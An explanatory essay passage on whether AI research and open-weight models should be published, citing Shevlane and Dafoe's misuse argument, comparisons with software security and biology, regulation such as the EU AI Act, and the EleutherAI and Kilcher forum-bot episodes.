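In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because much of it would exploit ordinary social habits. In one of their examples, criminals committed fraud by faking the voice of a company's chief executive on the telephone. No software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software that detects fake voices might help, but companies would have to monitor calls, and attackers can train their models to avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often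 than in computer security. They didn't consider the wider benefits of openness, so this isn't an argument against publishing in general.

Some of the best evidence of dangerous ability in open-weight models has since come from software, which they considered the easiest thing to fix. Easy fixes help with any single flaw, but people can keep using a published model to find new ones.

Defences are slower in biology, but anyone who wants to misuse published research still needs materials and skill, which gives society another chance if a journal makes a bad decision. A downloaded model is already a finished product. For a crime committed entirely on computers, the remaining obstacles are the model's own limits and the victim's defences.

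In biology, public funders and journals also support restraint, though they acted late over H5N1 and do little about hobbyists. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, and anyone can post a paper or a model without an editor's approval. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the largest models, including open ones, but elsewhere companies mostly decide for themselves what to release. Secrecy often benefits a company that is ahead, and openness may benefit one trying to catch up, so neither choice is good evidence of how dangerous a company thinks its model is.

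Individuals answer to even fewer institutions. MIRI's proposed treaty would make it illegal to publish some research, but for now a hobbyist's restraint is voluntary, as Leahy's was in 2019. Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who published the weights of their own language models. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned one of these models on several years of posts from a notoriously offensive internet forum, let it post there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face blocked downloads after researchers complained, but people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times.
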